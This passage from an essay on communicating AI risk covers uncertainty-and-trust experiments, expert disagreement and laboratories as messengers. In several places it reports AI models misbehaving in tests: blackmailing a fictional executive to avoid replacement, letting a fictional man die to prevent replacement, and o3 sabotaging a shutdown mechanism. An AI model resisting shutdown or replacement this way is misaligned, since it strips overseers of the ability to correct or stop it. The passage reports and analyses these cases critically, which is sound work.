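Open coalitions have less of a problem. The Inquirer reports that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders endorsed a shared declaration with priorities such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Not all the signatories share the movement's most extreme fears, but they can support the same demands and each give their own reasons.

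Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told an audience of video creators that he had learned to drop technical terms by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He tells them, "I think we might all die", and they usually want to hear more. The sentence is candid, and "I think" and "might" mark it as an uncertain opinion, but it leaves out how likely he thinks this is and the fact that many experts disagree. The strangers' curiosity shows that the sentence can start a conversation, but not that it persuades people.

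The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unqualified. Yudkowsky and Soares may well believe it, so the title can be candid and still give readers a poor idea of expert opinion. AI researchers' median estimate for a similar outcome was 5%, although that survey did not ask them to assume that anyone builds superintelligence. The Harvard event about the book came closer to passing the tests because the audience also heard objections. Kestin and Soares suggest that self-described experts were better placed to weigh these objections, including the idea that models trained on human writing may be easier to align with human aims. If so, some newcomers with higher estimates might lower them after further study. The evidence is thin, since only two experts lowered their estimates.

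Opponents say that blunt warnings can do harm. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. That does not establish that the book caused the attack, and OpenAI would benefit if its critics were quieter. Still, the attack is a good reason for anyone who predicts extinction to say clearly which responses they support and to rule out violence.

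Hanna and Bender are being candid when they discuss only harms such as wrongful arrests, because they consider the extinction scenarios imaginary. Their examples are also easier to check, though a single wrongful arrest, like a single staged blackmail, doesn't show how often such things happen. Someone who does take extinction seriously could mislead an audience by discussing only present harms, since listeners may conclude that experts fear nothing worse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The Inquirer writes that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Both can be true, since a danger can deserve attention without being imminent.

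Price thinks it is reckless to dismiss a danger because it has not happened yet. Six months before the *Challenger* disaster killed seven people, engineers warned managers that the shuttle's seals could fail catastrophically, and the night before the launch they argued against it. One objection is that a rule that counts every tiny chance of disaster would forbid almost everything. Price replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. Hanna and Bender reject those estimates, so their dispute with Ladish is mainly about the odds and only partly about how to communicate. Their worry about distraction has less support, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of it in their experiments with headlines.

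### What stating uncertainty does to trust

Communicators often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether it does. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other versions and experiments covered tigers in India, global temperatures and migration.

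The table gives the combined effect sizes (*d*) from the four experiments, compared with giving the number alone.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the range had about a 46% chance of trusting the number more than a randomly chosen person who saw no uncertainty. For someone who saw the vague sentence, the chance was about 35%. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the source. People's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty in migration figures.

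The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw the rate given as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered it less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but their trust in the number, the statisticians and the journalist was not significantly lower.

In the online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, single words such as "estimated" and "around" did not make a number seem less certain. Many warnings about AI also rely on single words to express uncertainty, such as "could" and "potentially". The researchers did not test these, but readers may overlook them too, which would be a reason to state the odds as figures.

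Stating uncertainty might affect trust differently for predictions, since nobody can look up the answer. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, studied both present and future figures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to the share of older patients who needed hospital care lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, but had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second experiment, with 2,309 Britons, adding a range of 371 to 1,081 to a forecast of 591 deaths a day did not significantly lower trust in the forecast or in the people behind it.

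Stating uncertainty never raised trust in these experiments, so nobody should expect it to win over a sceptical audience. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced people's trust in scientists. Averages may also hide opposite reactions. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

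Estimates of extinction from AI are a harder case than these because they vary much more. The top of the range was 1.1 times the bottom for unemployment and 2.9 times for the COVID-19 death forecast. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 50%, the ratio is 50. The COVID-19 range also came from statistical models, whereas the range for extinction would reflect disagreement between people. Readers might conclude from this that nobody knows, which would be fairly reasonable.

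### Telling people that experts disagree

No published experiment appears to have tested how telling people that AI experts disagree about extinction affects their trust or concern. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that disagreement among prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, contributes to the public's mixed reaction to AI. The surveys it cites show that people are divided about AI, but they don't show that disagreement among experts contributes to this.

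The closest experiments are in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for beneficial uses of AI. Messages about disagreement might lower that support, or might make people more cautious about AI in general, but the published results cannot settle this.

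Simply saying that experts disagree can also mislead. Take two invented panels of 100 experts:

| Panel | Put the chance of extinction below 10% | Put it at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 |

"Experts disagree" is true of both panels, but many readers would picture Panel B. Giving the two numbers avoids this and takes only a few more words. An experiment could have one group read "experts disagree", another read the actual split, and a third read only the median, then ask all three to estimate what experts think.

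### Laboratories as messengers

AI laboratories know more about their models' failures than anyone else, because they can test a model before releasing it. They also profit when a model seems powerful, and a frightening result can make it seem so.

The security experts Marcus Hutchins and Heather Ceylan made this charge after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel also told Straight Arrow that companies benefit from such stories, but that the stories could backfire. He thinks executives provoked the protests against data centres by repeatedly saying that AI is dangerous and will destroy jobs. If he is right, such stories are poor marketing to the public, though they might still impress investors or business customers.

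An honest company and a cynical one could announce the same failure, so readers learn more from an announcement's contents than from guessing at the company's motive. A company that only wants to look powerful has little reason to describe warnings it missed, explain how it set up the test, or report results that make its model look ordinary.

Defenders of disclosure usually answer the marketing charge by saying that silence would be worse. Goldman argues that companies which hide test results breed mistrust and make it harder for anyone to address the risks. Her examples from spring 2025 suggest that silence was a real possibility. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a "frontier" model. She also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had pointed out that the people who need such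 information are a small minority following the technology closely. But reporters read the same documents, so a laboratory cannot write only for specialists.

Laboratories that disclose more can easily look worse than those that disclose less, as in this made-up comparison:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it ran | 100 | 10 |
| Tests in which its model misbehaved | 10 | 3 |
| Failures it published | 10 | 0 |

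Suppose Company A's model misbehaves in 10% of tests and Company B's in 30%, but only A publishes its results. Someone who follows the news would hear about ten failures from A and none from B, so A could look worse because it was open. Anthropic faced this kind of backlash after it published its blackmail test. Rules that require every developer to publish the same information would reduce the penalty for openness, especially if developers also had to report how many tests they ran.

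Outside testers can fill some of the gaps. Days after OpenAI launched a public page about its safety tests, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow itself to be shut down. Palisade sells no competing model, but readers should know that its founder wants the public to hear about such dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, told the Inquirer there was "a real risk" of campaigners being too close to the companies. Some of the AI safety movement's most influential donors were early investors in Anthropic, and groups they fund should disclose this when they comment on Anthropic or its rivals.

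Surveys suggest that many people distrust AI companies, which puts the companies in a weak position as messengers. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes distrust of technology executives on both sides of the Atlantic, and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports distrust among young people.

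Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because of possible unintended consequences. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* gives their trustworthiness score as 2.97, compared with 3.56 to 3.60 for the others. Perceptions did not improve between 2024 and 2025. Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that this unease called for open, well-communicated assessment of how well AI regulation works.

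*The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites a study by Bentley University and Gallup in which Americans named transparency about the use of AI as the most effective way for organisations to address their concerns. But telling customers where a company uses AI is different from telling them that its model blackmailed someone in a test, and the openness people ask for in a survey may not reassure them.

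None of these surveys measured how people react to a warning from a laboratory. Researchers could attribute the same test result to Anthropic, a university or a government institute, then ask participants whether they believe it, how worried they are and how much they trust the source. Another version could have Anthropic state that it sells the model, to test whether this disclosure makes participants believe the result or trust Anthropic less.

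Laboratories can write more carefully without waiting for that experiment. Journalists shorten what they receive, so a laboratory should mention the fictional setting and the limited options in the same sentence as the percentage. A reporter could still cut these details, but only deliberately.

### One example rewritten

The blackmail test can show how the five tests work in practice. The "before" versions below are invented, though some are close to real headlines and titles.

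| Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| List entry | "No. 1: AI will blackmail you to survive" | "Blackmail. In a staged test that left them no milder way to avoid replacement, several AI models threatened a fictional executive. Nobody knows how often this could happen in real use. Our editors ordered this list by how much harm they think each danger could do, not by its likelihood." |
| Picture | A robot with glowing red eyes | Part of the test's inbox, with the caption "An email from the fictional company" |
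| Video title | "AI tried to murder an employee" | "In a staged test, 7 of 10 AI models usually let a fictional man die" |
| Test summary | "Anthropic's new AI blackmails engineers 84% of the time" | "In a fictional scenario that left Claude Opus 4 only blackmail or replacement, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs. With more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones. Anthropic, which sells Claude, ran the test. Some outside researchers doubt that staged tests reveal much about ordinary use." |

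The new list entry drops the threat to "you" and states that the order is the editors' opinion. It could keep its number because it now gives the basis for the ranking, but "No. 1" looks less impressive when readers know it is an opinion. If a campaign group paid for the list, the entry or its introduction should disclose that too.

The inbox picture is the least eye-catching. It has no face and no obvious menace, so a viewer scrolling on a phone may not notice it. But it shows the model's actual input, and nobody could mistake it for a photograph of a dangerous machine.

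The new video title is still alarming because the finding is alarming, but it no longer suggests a real victim or uses the word "murder". The title needs context, so the video's opening sentences should explain that the researchers built the scenario so that the man's death would prevent the model's replacement, that Anthropic called it "extremely contrived", and that the ten models were those with reportable results out of 16. If the creator leaves this for the end, most viewers will stop watching before they hear it.

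The test summary grows from nine words to nearly fifty, which is too long for a headline. "AI chose blackmail in a test with no milder option" would fit and keep the two most important facts. The longer summary was fair in May 2025, but anyone who uses it now should add that newer Claude models have avoided blackmail in every run of Anthropic's test, although they might recognise the scenario.

Careful versions will probably attract fewer people. *The guarded engagement loop* cites evidence that negative wording makes people more likely to engage with a headline, and the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought that less sensational stories about AI lose out for the same reason. A list or video can't inform people who never open it, so a creator has some excuse for choosing the most striking title that is still accurate.

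Some alarming claims may be less persuasive than they seem, however. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. This information barely changed their views on policy. A campaigner who stops using an exaggerated date may therefore lose little support, at least on jobs.

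Creators who already compare thumbnails and titles could also check for misunderstanding by showing each version to a few hundred people and asking whether a real employee had been in danger.
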